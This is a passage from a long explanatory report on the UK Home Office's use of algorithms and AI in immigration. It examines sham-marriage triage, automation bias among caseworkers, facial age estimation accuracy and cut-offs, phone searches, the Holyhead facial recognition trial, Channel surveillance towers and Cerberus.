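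An investigation can also lead to detention, deportation or the loss of a visa. In another case the Center describes, officers carried out a dawn raid over a suspected sham marriage, and the man spent four months in detention before the Home Office accepted that the relationship was genuine. It is not clear whether the triage tool had flagged either couple. The two cases are examples of what a red light can lead to, but they don't establish how often this happens.

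In another invented case, Grace, a British nurse, and Kofi, a student from Ghana, give notice of their marriage in Bristol. The registrar has met them and sees nothing suspicious, but has to refer them anyway. The tool rates them red, perhaps because of an age gap or perhaps for another reason that neither they nor the registrar will ever learn. When an official interviews them, Grace says they met in March and Kofi says April.

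At the interview, an official must judge whether confusion over a month is a lie or an ordinary disagreement between partners. The official already knows that the system marked this couple as a risk. A couple with a green rating would not have been interviewed, so the same confusion would never have come up. Public Law Project's accounts do not establish whether an official reviews a red rating before the investigation starts. If nobody does, the software in effect decides who is investigated, and officials judge the couple only afterwards.

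A green light matters too, because it ends the inquiry. If the Home Office never investigates couples who get a green light, it won't find out how many sham marriages the tool misses, and those couples' records will make the tool look more accurate than it is. Investigating a small random sample of them would solve this problem, but it would put some couples through an intrusive process with no reason to suspect them.

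### Has the marriage tool changed?

There is no public sign that the marriage screening tool has changed since 2021. In October 2026, Chiusi still describes a tool that automatically gives a red or green light, which matches the 2021 documents. Public Law Project, a charity, began a legal challenge between those dates. Its announcement, *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, calls the two results "pass" and "fail", which seem to be different names for the same ratings.

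The Home Office could have retrained the model or changed the criteria without telling anyone, so the matching descriptions are weak evidence that nothing changed. An unchanged model would be more worrying, because its training data must come from before April 2019, when marrying an EU citizen in Britain could bring a right to live there under free movement law. Free movement ended on 31 December 2020. The reasons for entering a sham marriage, and the kinds of couple who might do so, have probably changed since then, so a model that still relies on the old referrals would be using outdated patterns.

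### Automation bias

Both tools depend on officials being willing to disagree with them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason not to. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right, and others had only the instruments, which were always accurate.

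When the aid failed, the students who had it did worse than those who didn't. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and they followed wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it. Similarly, an immigration official could overlook an urgent case because IPIC never listed it, or follow wrong advice by accepting the recommendation to consider Samuel's removal while the solicitor's letter is in the post tray.

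Caseworkers have more training and more time than students in a simulator, and they know that a mistake could ruin someone's life. But they may also face backlogs and targets, and they rarely have anything like an instrument panel that is always right. The experiment shows that the problem is real and that having the correct information within reach does not prevent it, but it can't show how common the problem is at the Home Office.

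There is little evidence from the Home Office itself. Public Law Project's *Home Office refuses to explain secret sham marriage algorithm* (2021) names automation bias as one of three main concerns about the marriage tool, but does not measure it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, had raised a similar concern when it took the Home Office to court over a tool that sorted visa applications. It argued, among other things, that the tool encouraged officials to look for confirmation of its rating. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) reports that the Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020. The Home Office promised a redesign that would consider "unconscious bias and the use of nationality". Monckton Chambers' barristers represented the charity, and because the Home Office withdrew the tool in response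 to the claim, the point about confirmation remains one side's argument, not a finding.

It would be useful to know how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, but the figure would be ambiguous. If they accepted 98%, they might be rubber-stamping, or the rules might be very good. The Home Office could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the list, counting how many of them officials catch, and stopping the rest before anyone acts on them. Airport security managers test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons.

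### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office responds that people make the decisions. It told the ICO that IPIC "provides recommendations only" and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. The ICO accepted this and said the user guides supported it.

The ICO's conclusion carries some weight because it saw the withheld material in full. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep documents secret, and it relied on guides that set out what staff should do, without observing their work. Staff could comply with a rule that somebody must review each recommendation whether they reviewed it carefully or spent two seconds on it.

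The reply is weaker still for the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, a related system that the Home Office uses when reviewing whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International, which complained to the data protection regulator about both tools in August 2025, found that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag on or switch to a tracking device that the person carries. The tool can also generate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time the person must wear the tag. An official may review the case every three months, but if Privacy International has read the documents correctly, nobody exercises any judgement over that minimum.

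## How are age estimation and phone searches used on people who arrive?

IPIC and the marriage triage tool use records already on file, but facial age estimation and phone searches collect new information from the person, often soon after a small boat lands, when officials may have no documents to go on. The Home Office is still testing age estimation and has not yet used it to decide anyone's age. Officers have had a new power to take phones since January 2026, but it is much less clear what software does with the contents.

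### What depends on being under 18

Local councils have duties towards unaccompanied children under the Children Act 1989, including a duty to accommodate them. A child also has a responsible adult at the asylum interview, and the caseworker should be readier to give them the benefit of the doubt. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, explains that a young person can lose these protections if officials decide they are an adult. They go into adult accommodation and the adult asylum procedure, and the Home Office may detain them. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, adds in its investigation *Asylum by Algorithm* that children classed as adults often have to share bedrooms with adults they don't know and can face forced removal.

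Mistaking an adult for a child can also do harm, because the adult may be placed in care or in a school with children. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to its plans, points out that adults have a reason to lie about their age, since children get protections that adults don't. It also says that some children claim to be adults to avoid being separated from their friends, and that some people don't know how old they are.

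### How officers decide now

Immigration officers make the first decision about a person's age where they meet them. If the person has no valid document and officers doubt the age given, they can treat the person as an adult only when two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". Otherwise, the person counts as a child for the time being and goes to a council. Its social workers may then carry out a longer "Merton-compliant" assessment, named after a 2003 court case that set standards for them. The National Age Assessment Board has done some of this work for councils since 2023, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office should "engage and communicate better" with local authorities*.

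Under this rule, a child who looks 19 should go to a council, but one who looks 25 may never meet a social worker, because the officers' decision stands unless somebody challenges it. Jha notes that there is no right of appeal, only judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, reasoning that people should deal with mistakes by challenging individual decisions.

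David Bolt, then the borders inspector, examined how well the system worked between July 2024 and February 2025. His sample of 100 initial decisions included 29 people whom officers had treated as adults and whose ages councils later decided. Councils found that 22 of the 29 were children.

Officers may be wrong about fewer than three-quarters of the people they class as adults. Someone who really is 25 has less reason to seek a council's opinion, so the 29 probably include too few adults, and social workers can be wrong too. But even if officers got every other decision in the sample right, they got 22 out of 100 wrong by the councils' assessments, which is a poor record for a test meant to give the benefit of the doubt.

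Bolt (2025), in *Inspection report published*, says the Home Office accepted all eight of his recommendations, which covered training, guidance, assurance, resources and communication. One was to tell councils how many people in their areas the Home Office had assessed as adults after they claimed to be children. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that works with refugees and survivors of trafficking, said the inspection showed that a decade of concerns about "perfunctory" visual assessments had still not been addressed.

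The mistakes have continued since the inspection. Biometric Update, a trade news site, cites Home Office figures obtained by the foundation showing that 755 children were wrongly identified as adults in 2025. It also reports that about 7% of the 111,000 people who claim asylum each year undergo an age assessment, which would be nearly 7,800 people. It gives a rate of 17% for adults wrongly identified as children in the second half of 2025, but doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of.

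### How a model estimates age

Facial age estimation software converts a photograph into a set of numbers describing the face. It then uses patterns learned from photographs of people of known age to estimate an age, such as 19, or an age range. An operator can also set it to give a yes or no answer to whether someone is above a certain age. Unlike facial recognition, the software does not search a database or identify the person.

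The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models on about 11 million images from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The best model's error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 since the tests began. Even the top systems have an error of around 2.5 years between the ages of 16 and 18, according to the Home Office guide.

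The guide says the models are less accurate at this boundary, which is odd because 2.5 years is a smaller error than 3.1. The figures may come from different tests. Either way, an error of this size matters most around 18. The Home Office will treat a 40-year-old the same way if a model estimates their age as 43, but a 17-year-old estimated to be 20 may end up in an adult hostel.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the photograph and the person in it. NIST found higher error rates for female faces in almost every comparison, and accuracy varies with ethnicity too. Better training data might help, but developers have trouble getting it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) set out to examine gaps in the data behind age-checking tools generally, but focused on age estimation because access to training and testing data was such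 a large part of the problem.

### What a buffer does

Suppose a model's age estimates are right on average, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years. The standard deviation of a normal distribution is about 1.25 times its mean absolute error, so here it is about 3.1 years. If the model assesses 1,000 children who are all exactly 17, it will put a child at 18 or over whenever its estimate is at least a year too high, which is about a third of a standard deviation. This happens 37.5% of the time, so a cut-off of 18 would class 375 of the children as adults.

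A buffer, also called a "challenge age", reduces this number by raising the cut-off. Shops that sell alcohol often use 25. The table applies several cut-offs to the same imaginary model and adds 1,000 people who are exactly 22.

| Model classes a person as an adult if the estimate is at least | 17-year-olds classed as adults, per 1,000 | 22-year-olds classed as children, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
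| 18 | 375 | 101 |
| 21 | 101 | 375 |
| 23 | 28 | 625 |
| 25 | 5 | 831 |

With a cut-off of 25, the model misclassifies almost none of the 17-year-olds, but it classifies most of the 22-year-olds as children. The buffer does not make the model better at telling the two groups apart. Somebody still has to decide how many adults to accept in children's services in order to keep one child out of adult accommodation.

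Real models seem to do worse than this imaginary one. Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on tests of seven algorithms with 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Even the best algorithm, which the report did not name, put the average 17-year-old at over 18. If the imaginary model added one year to every estimate, a cut-off of 18 would class 500 of the 1,000 17-year-olds as adults, and a cut-off of 21 would class 169 as adults.

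Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's April 2026 results for Cognitec, the company whose algorithm the Home Office has chosen. With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's system classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in well-lit photographs taken at an immigration office, and more than two-thirds in webcam pictures from the US border. The imaginary model would misclassify only about 26% of 16-year-olds as adults.

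The border pictures may be the better guide to what would happen in Dover. The Home Office's test included about 500 people photographed when officials first met them, and the internal report called the quality of those pictures "routinely worse" than in pictures of the same people taken months later. Its analysts could not tell whether the estimates were poor mainly because of the photographs or because of the state people were in after the journey.

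Disputed cases are also likely to be harder than those in a general test. According to the guide, officers would not use the software if they were satisfied from the start that someone was a child. The children who did get an estimate would therefore tend to be those who look old for their age, and the model also relies on appearance. The Helen Bamber Foundation says existing evidence suggests that AI and people make similar patterns of error when judging age. If so, when an officer thinks a boy looks 23 and the software also estimates 23, the estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because both could be making the same error.

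### Where the Home Office programme stands

Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced the plan in July 2025, after the Home Office had spent several years considering other methods, including X-rays and MRI scans. The Home Office first aimed to introduce the technology in the asylum system by 2026, as the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, but the target is now 2027.

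On 28 May 2026 the Home Office awarded the contract to Akhter Computers, a Harlow company, and Cognitec Systems, a German facial recognition company. The contract is worth £322,000 over three years, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*. Testing was due to continue throughout 2026. A trial on live asylum cases would follow in 2027 at Western Jet Foil, the processing centre in Dover, with a wider rollout planned for the middle of that year.

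Open Rights Group's October press release, *New report*, wrongly listed age estimation among the current uses of AI. According to the Home Office guide, the technology is "not currently in operational use", and Jha still described it as a plan in November. Chiusi's summary, "trialled or used", is accurate about the trial.

The main safeguard in the guide is that an officer will always make the decision and treat the estimate as one piece of information among several. The existing rule about people who look "significantly over 18" and the fuller assessments by social workers would continue. The Home Office also told Lighthouse Reports that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, would independently review its testing and trial reports.

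These safeguards leave out important details. The guide says that facial age estimation "can" allow a margin of error similar to the one officers apply, but it does not commit the Home Office to a particular cut-off, and the table shows how much depends on that choice. It also does not say whether both officers would see the estimate before they decide. If they did, their judgements would no longer be independent, and one software error could affect both.

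Officers can also overrule the estimate in either direction. An officer could ignore an estimate of 23 because a teenager seems frightened and childish, but could also ignore an estimate of 16 and treat the person as an adult. The Home Office could protect children better by requiring a social worker's assessment before anyone whose estimate falls below the cut-off is treated as an adult. That rule would help some children whom officers now misjudge, and it couldn't send any extra children to adult accommodation.

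### The objections and the government's case

Human Rights Watch and Foxglove drafted an open letter to the Home Office in June 2026, and 63 organisations, including Open Rights Group, signed it. Human Rights Watch published the letter as *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum*. The next day, in *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees*, Human Rights Watch called on the Home Office to scrap the plans.

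The letter argues that the technology is least precise at the ages for which the Home Office wants to use it, and that it discriminates against women and people of colour. It adds that children seeking asylum often look older than they are after violence, malnutrition, lack of sleep, or exposure to salt water at sea. The leaked Home Office report offers some support for this. It says stress and travel appear to affect accuracy, although its analysts could not test this systematically.

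The signatories also argue that the Home Office faces a dilemma over training data. They say a model can't be accurate about asylum-seeking children unless it has been trained on their faces, but nobody could lawfully have obtained consent to use their photographs. The claim about accuracy is plausible. The one about consent is weaker as it stands, because consent is only one of the grounds on which data protection law allows an organisation to use personal data. The Home Office would still have to say which ground it relied on, and the signatories ask it to do so in their letter.

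The letter also asks for the test results, the impact assessments and an explanation of how a young person could contest an age estimate. Foxglove was still demanding the impact assessments in late October through *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page aimed at the Home Secretary.

The government's best argument for facial age estimation is that the present method is unreliable too. The guide describes officers working under pressure to process many new arrivals, and says that no technique can establish an exact age without documents. Facial age estimation would take seconds, avoid the intrusion of an X-ray, and give officers a check on their judgement whose limits scientists can measure. Bolt's findings support the claim that the present method is unreliable. Until recently, the Home Office did little to find out how often officers were wrong when they judged age by sight.

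But the flaws in the existing method don't show that adding the software would improve it. To find out, the Home Office would need to compare the decisions of officers who see the estimates with those of officers who don't, in cases where a council later settles the person's age. Knowing an algorithm's error on visa photographs doesn't answer this question, especially if officers tend to defer to the machine. Anna Bacciarelli, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, raised this concern about automation bias with Lighthouse Reports.

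Ministers have also given two reasons for buying the software. The guide mostly presents it as a way to protect children, while Norris, then the minister, said it would ensure that people who "game the system" are "identified, detained and removed without delay". These aims call for different cut-offs. A high cut-off protects children but lets most adults in their early twenties through, as in the table. Lowering it catches more of those adults but also wrongly classifies more children as adults.

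The British Association of Social Workers would rather leave age assessment to social workers. Its interim chief executive, Sam Baron, argues that AI may not distinguish between a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old from Syria, whereas a social worker can ask about their lives. This is a good reason not to replace a full assessment with a photograph, and the Home Office says it won't. It is also a reason to involve social workers earlier, because a child may never get a full assessment if two officers class them as an adult.

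### The power to take a phone

A phone can reveal far more about a person than their face can. Privacy International says that extracting a phone's data can give the authorities a wide range of material, including call records, private messages, photographs, personal notes and health app data, and that most of it will usually have nothing to do with an investigation.

Between April and November 2020 the Home Office had a secret policy of seizing the phones of people who arrived by small boat. On 25 March 2022 the High Court ruled that this blanket policy breached data protection law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Home Office had relied on section 48 of the Immigration Act 2016, but the court held that the section covered searches of premises and could not justify searching asylum seekers, as the Electronic Immigration Network reported.

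In a later ruling, the court blamed a "collective failure of governance" and ordered the Home Office to tell the people affected that it had breached their rights. Morning Star's *Home Office's unlawful policy of seizing Channel-crossing asylum seekers' phones* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds, while Open Rights Group puts it in the thousands. In reply to an FOI request, the Home Office (2022) counted 4,925 extractions in 2020. That figure covers the whole year and may include phones that officials took for other reasons, so it doesn't show which estimate is right.

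The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 has since given officers a specific power, which came into force in January 2026. Devlin's *Migrants' phones and sim cards to be seized without need for arrest* reports that they can take phones and SIM cards without arresting anyone. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that a device holds intelligence useful for prosecuting smugglers, according to GB News' *Border Force to seize mobile phones from small-boat migrants*. New equipment at the Manston processing centre in Kent lets them extract the data on the spot.

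Open Rights Group opposed the power while it was going through Parliament. Alsherif (2025), in *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill*, objected that officers would not need a warrant, that they could keep the data for as long as they thought "necessary" and pass it to other agencies, and that losing a phone could cut people off from their lawyers and families. She wrote that officers would have to suspect the person of having committed an offence, which would be a stricter test than the one GB News reports. The test GB News reports would let officers search a passenger they don't suspect of anything, because the smuggler's number might be in the phone.

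This version also fits better with Alsherif's main worry, that officers might presume nearly everyone who arrives by small boat with a phone has relevant information. In 2025, 41,472 people arrived by small boat. The Act fixes two defects of the 2020 policy by giving the power a clear legal basis and making it public. But if officers treat the crossing itself as grounds for suspicion, they could search almost as many people as under the blanket policy, and the courts might have to decide again whether that is compatible with Article 8.

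### What AI does with the data

The AI described in Chiusi's report is meant to search these phones for evidence of suspected immigration offences, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Open Rights Group's published summary does not include the software's name, details of what it looks for, or the number of phones it has processed.

The extraction of data from phones is much better documented than the use of AI to analyse it. Privacy International's *The Policing Bill* refers to an August 2018 contract under which the Home Office bought extraction kits from Cellebrite, an Israeli company. The contract, the 2020 count, the High Court case and the equipment at Manston leave no doubt that officials copy data from migrants' phones. None of this shows that they use AI to analyse the data, because an investigator can search a copied phone by typing in a name or number.

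The Home Office probably uses some automated analysis, because one phone can hold tens of thousands of messages, often in languages the officer doesn't read, and commercial products can translate text, group photographs by what they show, and find contacts that appear on several devices. Any claim about which of these functions it uses would be a guess. Some tools could also do much more harm than others. A translation tool might mistranslate a sentence, but an interpreter could later correct the error. A tool that scored passengers as likely smugglers might flag a man who texted the organisers and collected the fares for his family, because his messages would look much like a smuggler's.

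Some other European countries go further. *Mobile phone data analysis as part of the asylum procedure* (Vavoula, 2025) describes software that automatically generates a report from a claimant's phone, which officials can use to establish identity or assess the claim. Germany has passed legislation for this. The AI search that Open Rights Group describes in Britain is for evidence of offences, and the group's summary does not suggest that caseworkers receive the results when they decide whether someone needs protection.

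## What do facial recognition, drones and surveillance towers do at the border?

Facial recognition and coastal surveillance are meant to find people before they are in front of an officer, who may then estimate their age or search their phone. For example, facial recognition could identify a ferry passenger with a deportation order, and coastal surveillance could detect 50 people in an inflatable boat in the Dover Strait. The Home Office has published detailed rules and results for its facial recognition trial, but very little about how well its towers and drones work.

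### How the cameras pick out a face

Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) divides the process into six stages. Staff start with a watchlist of photographs, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template. A camera then films people walking through a chosen part of the port. The software finds the faces in the footage, makes a template of each, and compares it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert.

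At Holyhead the threshold was 0.64. If a passenger's closest match scored 0.58, the system would raise no alert and would delete their template immediately. A score of 0.70 would trigger an alert. These scores aren't probabilities, so 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the system then misses more people who are on the list.

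A police officer operates the equipment and checks each alert first. According to the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), an officer who thinks the faces match refers the alert to an immigration officer, who also checks it. If they agree, a colleague approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and legal status before deciding what to do. Passengers are free to avoid the cameras, and officers can't treat avoiding them as sufficient grounds for further inquiry.

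The trial's watchlist consisted of people with a deportation order against them and people wanted for an immigration-related crime. Immigration Enforcement's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* (2026) explains that staff take the names from casework records, find the matching photographs in the Home Office's biometric database, and check a sample of 100 records for errors. They leave out anyone under 18, but the cameras still scan the faces of children who walk past.

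### The trial at Holyhead

Holyhead is the main port for ferry passengers from the Republic of Ireland. The UK does not routinely check the passports of people arriving from Ireland, so a camera at the port could pick out someone no officer would otherwise have stopped. The Home Office chose Holyhead because intelligence suggested people were using it to return in breach of deportation orders, according to The Irish Times' *Irish officials were warned in advance* (2026).

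PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reported the plan, which involved two police forces, a few days before the cameras first went up. The November figures below come from the official results, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026). The February figures come from The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*.

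| Dates | People on watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | About 4,867 | 5,474 | 2 | 0 | 1 "arrest or disposal" |
| Week of 23 February 2026 | 6,535 | Roughly 2,500 or more | 0 | 0 | 2, not explained |

The February face count is an estimate, as there seems to be no exact public figure. The Detail reports a total of more than 10,000 faces across all the trials, including 7,512 from the two November exercises. There also seems to be no public figure for the number of cameras.

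The arrests are also puzzling. In November, officers stopped both people the system correctly flagged, but the official results include only one "arrest or disposal" and no account of what happened to the other person. In February, the system flagged nobody, yet officers arrested two people during the operation, and the Home Office did not explain how the arrests were connected to the cameras. Officers may have stopped them for another reason. The Home Office should know, because its procedures require staff to record anyone they stop without an alert, and why.

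The result on false alerts is encouraging. When something has not happened in 10,000 attempts, a standard rule of thumb puts its true rate below about three in 10,000, well within the Home Office's limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. At Holyhead, at least, the system rarely sends officers after the wrong person, although an overall rate could hide differences between groups.

Immigration Enforcement's policy describes a simple test of how well the system recognises people, which involves adding some staff to a special watchlist, having them walk past the cameras and counting the alerts. If the system flags nine out of ten, its "true recognition rate" is 90%. The published November results don't include this rate, so it is unclear how many people on the watchlist the system missed. Two alerts could mean that two people on the watchlist came through the port, or that ten did and the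 cameras missed eight.

People on the watchlist may also have stayed away. Immigration Enforcement (2025) announced the February trial on its website a week in advance, and the procedures call for signs before the scanning area. Such notice is fair to the thousands of passengers nobody is looking for, but it also lets a returning deportee who reads it travel the following week. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reasonably questioned the technology's effectiveness because of this outcome, but the trial would have produced the same figures if the cameras worked perfectly and hardly anyone on the list sailed.

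### From one port to the street

In February 2026 Immigration Enforcement's rules allowed the cameras only at ports, and only to look for the two groups on the Holyhead watchlist. The policy described both restrictions as applying to "current" deployments. The Home Office relaxed one of them on 8 October, when it published a new version that also covers administrative enforcement (immigration cases handled outside the criminal law), according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Officers still may not act on an automated alert alone.

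The Home Office is also considering the cameras for transport hubs and public events, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported in November. Harkness (2026), in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, dates the first reports of the plan to 4 November. On the same day, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

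The good record on false alerts might not continue after the move. Suppose 100,000 people a day pass through a large station. The Home Office's limit would allow 100 false alerts a day, and the lower rate suggested by the Holyhead figures could still produce up to 30. A longer watchlist would produce more, because each passer-by would be compared with more faces. Officers would have to check every alert, and they would presumably become less careful as the alerts added up.

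Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects to the expansion itself because he regards looking for people suspected of administrative breaches as fundamentally different from looking for criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, points to past errors in eVisas, the digital proof of immigration status. She warns that a watchlist drawn from the same databases could lead officers to stop people wrongly.

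Narita's point is serious because the accuracy figures would not reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a court has cancelled a man's deportation order but nobody has updated his file. The camera recognises him, an officer confirms he is the man in the photograph, and the Home Office counts the alert as correct. The check of 100 records might not catch the mistake either. If 1% of the records on a list of 6,535 were wrong, about 65 people would be at risk, and a random sample of 100 would contain no errors 37% of the time.

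### The towers on the Channel coast

Anduril's towers monitor the sea from Kent and East Sussex. *The UK's AI Borders*, an investigation by Storey hosted by the Migrants' Rights Network, describes them as 5.5 metres tall, with radar, thermal cameras and ordinary cameras that can detect small boats up to nine miles away. The Home Office would not disclose the towers' locations, so Storey used visits, first-hand accounts and public sources to identify ten between Hastings and Margate. He believed eight were operating in April 2025.

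The best official description of the work is in the Home Office's *Channel Operations Land Based ISR and Common Operating Picture*, a July 2025 notice to potential bidders for the next contract. ("ISR" stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) The notice describes what the department wanted to buy, so Anduril's existing towers may differ in some details.

The Home Office wanted "autonomous" sensors, which in this notice means sensors that can detect, track and identify small boats by themselves. With most coastal radars and cameras, an operator has to interpret the raw pictures and steer the equipment. With an autonomous system, a radar might pick up something low in the water, and the software would turn a camera towards it, classify it as a likely migrant boat, and follow it. The sensors would do some of the processing, and a central program would combine their data with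 information from other equipment.

The operators then receive a live map showing the boats, which decision-makers and crews can consult at the same time. People still decide whether to send a vessel, and nothing in the notice gives the software that power. The notice requires "identifying" boats, not the people in them.

The Home Office wants help finding migrant boats because they are hard to detect. It defines one as an inflatable about eight metres long that rises only 1.25 metres above the water, carries 40 to 60 people, and has no transponder to broadcast its position. Conventional radar doesn't pick up such boats easily. The department doesn't appear to have published how many of them the towers miss, or how often the towers misidentify other objects as migrant boats.

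The same technology has military uses. Janes, a defence publisher, describes Anduril's towers and its Lattice software protecting bases by detecting intruders and giving operators options for "mitigation or engagement". The British army uses Lattice in a project to find and strike targets faster, according to Privacy International's *Dual-use tech*. These uses are relevant to who should run border surveillance and where the data might go, but they aren't evidence that the towers in Kent are used for anything beyond surveillance.

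### What the towers cost

The Home Office awarded Anduril the contract in June 2022 without open competition. In reply to an FOI request from another researcher, Anna Christoforou, it gave the value as £16.1 million over three years. The Cabinet Office's award notice, *Common Operating Picture & Command Interface (COPCI) contract* (2025), gives £21.1 million over four years, to 22 June 2026. The Home Office probably extended the contract by a year for another £5 million. The government published the notice on 6 June 2025, almost three years after the contract began.

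The Home Office expected the next contract to be worth about £12 million over two years. The supplier would own and operate the equipment and make its own arrangements for the land, and the department would buy the service. The July 2025 notice did not commit the department to buying anything, and neither notice lists who has run the service since Anduril's published term ended. Chiusi still counted foreign-built towers among the systems in use in October 2026.

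### Drones and satellites

Drones can cover areas the towers can't. The Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, so a tower in Kent with a nine-mile range could not detect a boat leaving a French beach. Tekever, a Portuguese manufacturer, said in 2021 that the Home Office was using its drones to "help prevent illegal migration". Storey adds that the government was reportedly increasing its drone flights in 2024, though he found it hard to get details.

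It is unclear whether the Home Office also uses Ghost, a small Anduril drone. CNN reported in 2023 that the Home Office had access to two of them, and other reports linked these to a £6.7 million deal between Anduril and the Ministry of Defence. But when Storey asked, the Home Office said Anduril was not contracted to supply it with this technology. Both accounts could be true if the Home Office borrowed the drones from the military.

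There is even less evidence about satellites. Open Rights Group's summary and press release list "AI-powered drones and satellites" together, without naming a satellite system, its operator or the task the AI performs. Software can search satellite images for small vessels, but ORG's public account doesn't make clear whether the Home Office relies on it to do so in the Channel or has only tried it.

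### Saving lives or stopping boats

The Home Office has given two different purposes for watching the Channel. In the July 2025 notice, it said the unit buying the system exists to end "the viability of the small boats route". It said "operational first responders" would see the live map, but did not mention rescue. In March 2024, however, it refused to give Storey the tower locations, arguing that disclosure could put migrants in "even greater jeopardy" by making them harder for British and French rescue patrols to find.

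Rescue and immigration enforcement are compatible up to a point. Both require a crew to find an overloaded inflatable, and often the crew will be doing both. Two of the towers on Storey's list stand at coastguard sites, one of them the rescue coordination centre in Dover, so rescuers plausibly use the data. The shared sites don't prove this, and the coastguard's own account of the towers would be better evidence.

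Storey thinks the rescue argument is a pretext. He argues that surveillance pushes people towards more remote and dangerous routes and makes them more dependent on smugglers. He cites research from the US-Mexico border, where similar towers are part of a system that has shifted migrants into deadlier terrain. He also notes that a record number of people died trying to cross the Channel in 2024.

The American comparison only partly fits. Someone crossing the desert may walk further to avoid a tower because being seen could mean arrest and removal. Many people in small boats intend to claim asylum when they arrive, so they have less reason to hide from surveillance on the English coast and may be glad if a patrol sees them. Surveillance that helps police stop launches in France is more likely to have the effect Storey describes, since smugglers could respond by using more distant beaches or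 launching in a hurry.

The deaths in 2024 don't show whether surveillance endangers migrants either, because the weather, the number of crossings and how crowded the boats are also affect how many people die. In its refusal letter, the Home Office was describing the danger of publishing details about the technology, so Storey goes too far when he takes the letter as an acknowledgement that surveillance itself endangers migrants.

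Chiusi's own argument is more modest. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, he asks how the public can judge whether the towers "contribute to saving lives or ending them" when the authorities keep the results secret. He exaggerates when he adds that the towers' "very existence" is shrouded in secrecy, since the government has published the contract naming Anduril. But he is right about the results, because a contract notice can show what the towers cost but not whether they have saved lives.

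The Home Office and the coastguard could do much to establish whether surveillance helps rescuers by recording, for each boat, when and how someone first detected it, when rescuers learned of it, when they reached it, and what condition the passengers were in. A tower probably added little if a passenger had phoned for help 20 minutes before it detected the boat, but it may have saved everyone aboard if it detected the boat an hour before any call on a cold night.

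Researchers could then compare rescue times on days with similar weather when a tower was working and when it was out of service. Rescue times would be a better measure than deaths alone, because every rescue has one and deaths are rare enough that a single disaster can distort a year's figures. To test Storey's argument, researchers would also need to know where boats set off and how crowded they were, before and after surveillance increased. The Home Office could release much of this as totals, months later, without revealing any tower's position.

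It is unclear whether the towers reduce small-boat crossings. More than 41,000 people still arrived by small boat in 2025, the third full year of Anduril's contract, so the towers hadn't made the route unviable, but the number might have been higher or the same without them. A tower can only detect a boat that has already set out, so any deterrent effect would have to come from what the authorities do with the information, such as using the footage to prosecute the person steering. Storey asked the government whether it used tower data in criminal or asylum cases, and in April 2025 he was still waiting for an answer.

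## What is Cerberus, and can it predict threats?

The Home Office wants Cerberus to analyse data about passengers and goods before they reach the border and identify which ones officers should check. Towers and facial recognition cameras, by contrast, can only pick out people who are already at sea or walking through a port. Chiusi sees Cerberus as part of a shift towards "predictive" enforcement, in which the authorities look for threats they don't yet know about.

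### The problem of separate systems

Airlines send the Home Office passengers' passport details and booking records, and freight companies send information about their cargo. Border Force, the part of the Home Office that carries out checks at ports and airports, has had to search several systems to use all this information. The Home Office's *Cerberus Project accounting officer assessment* (2022) calls this a "critical gap". An officer investigating a haulier might have to search one system for the haulier's lorries and another for his flights, and could miss the connection between them.

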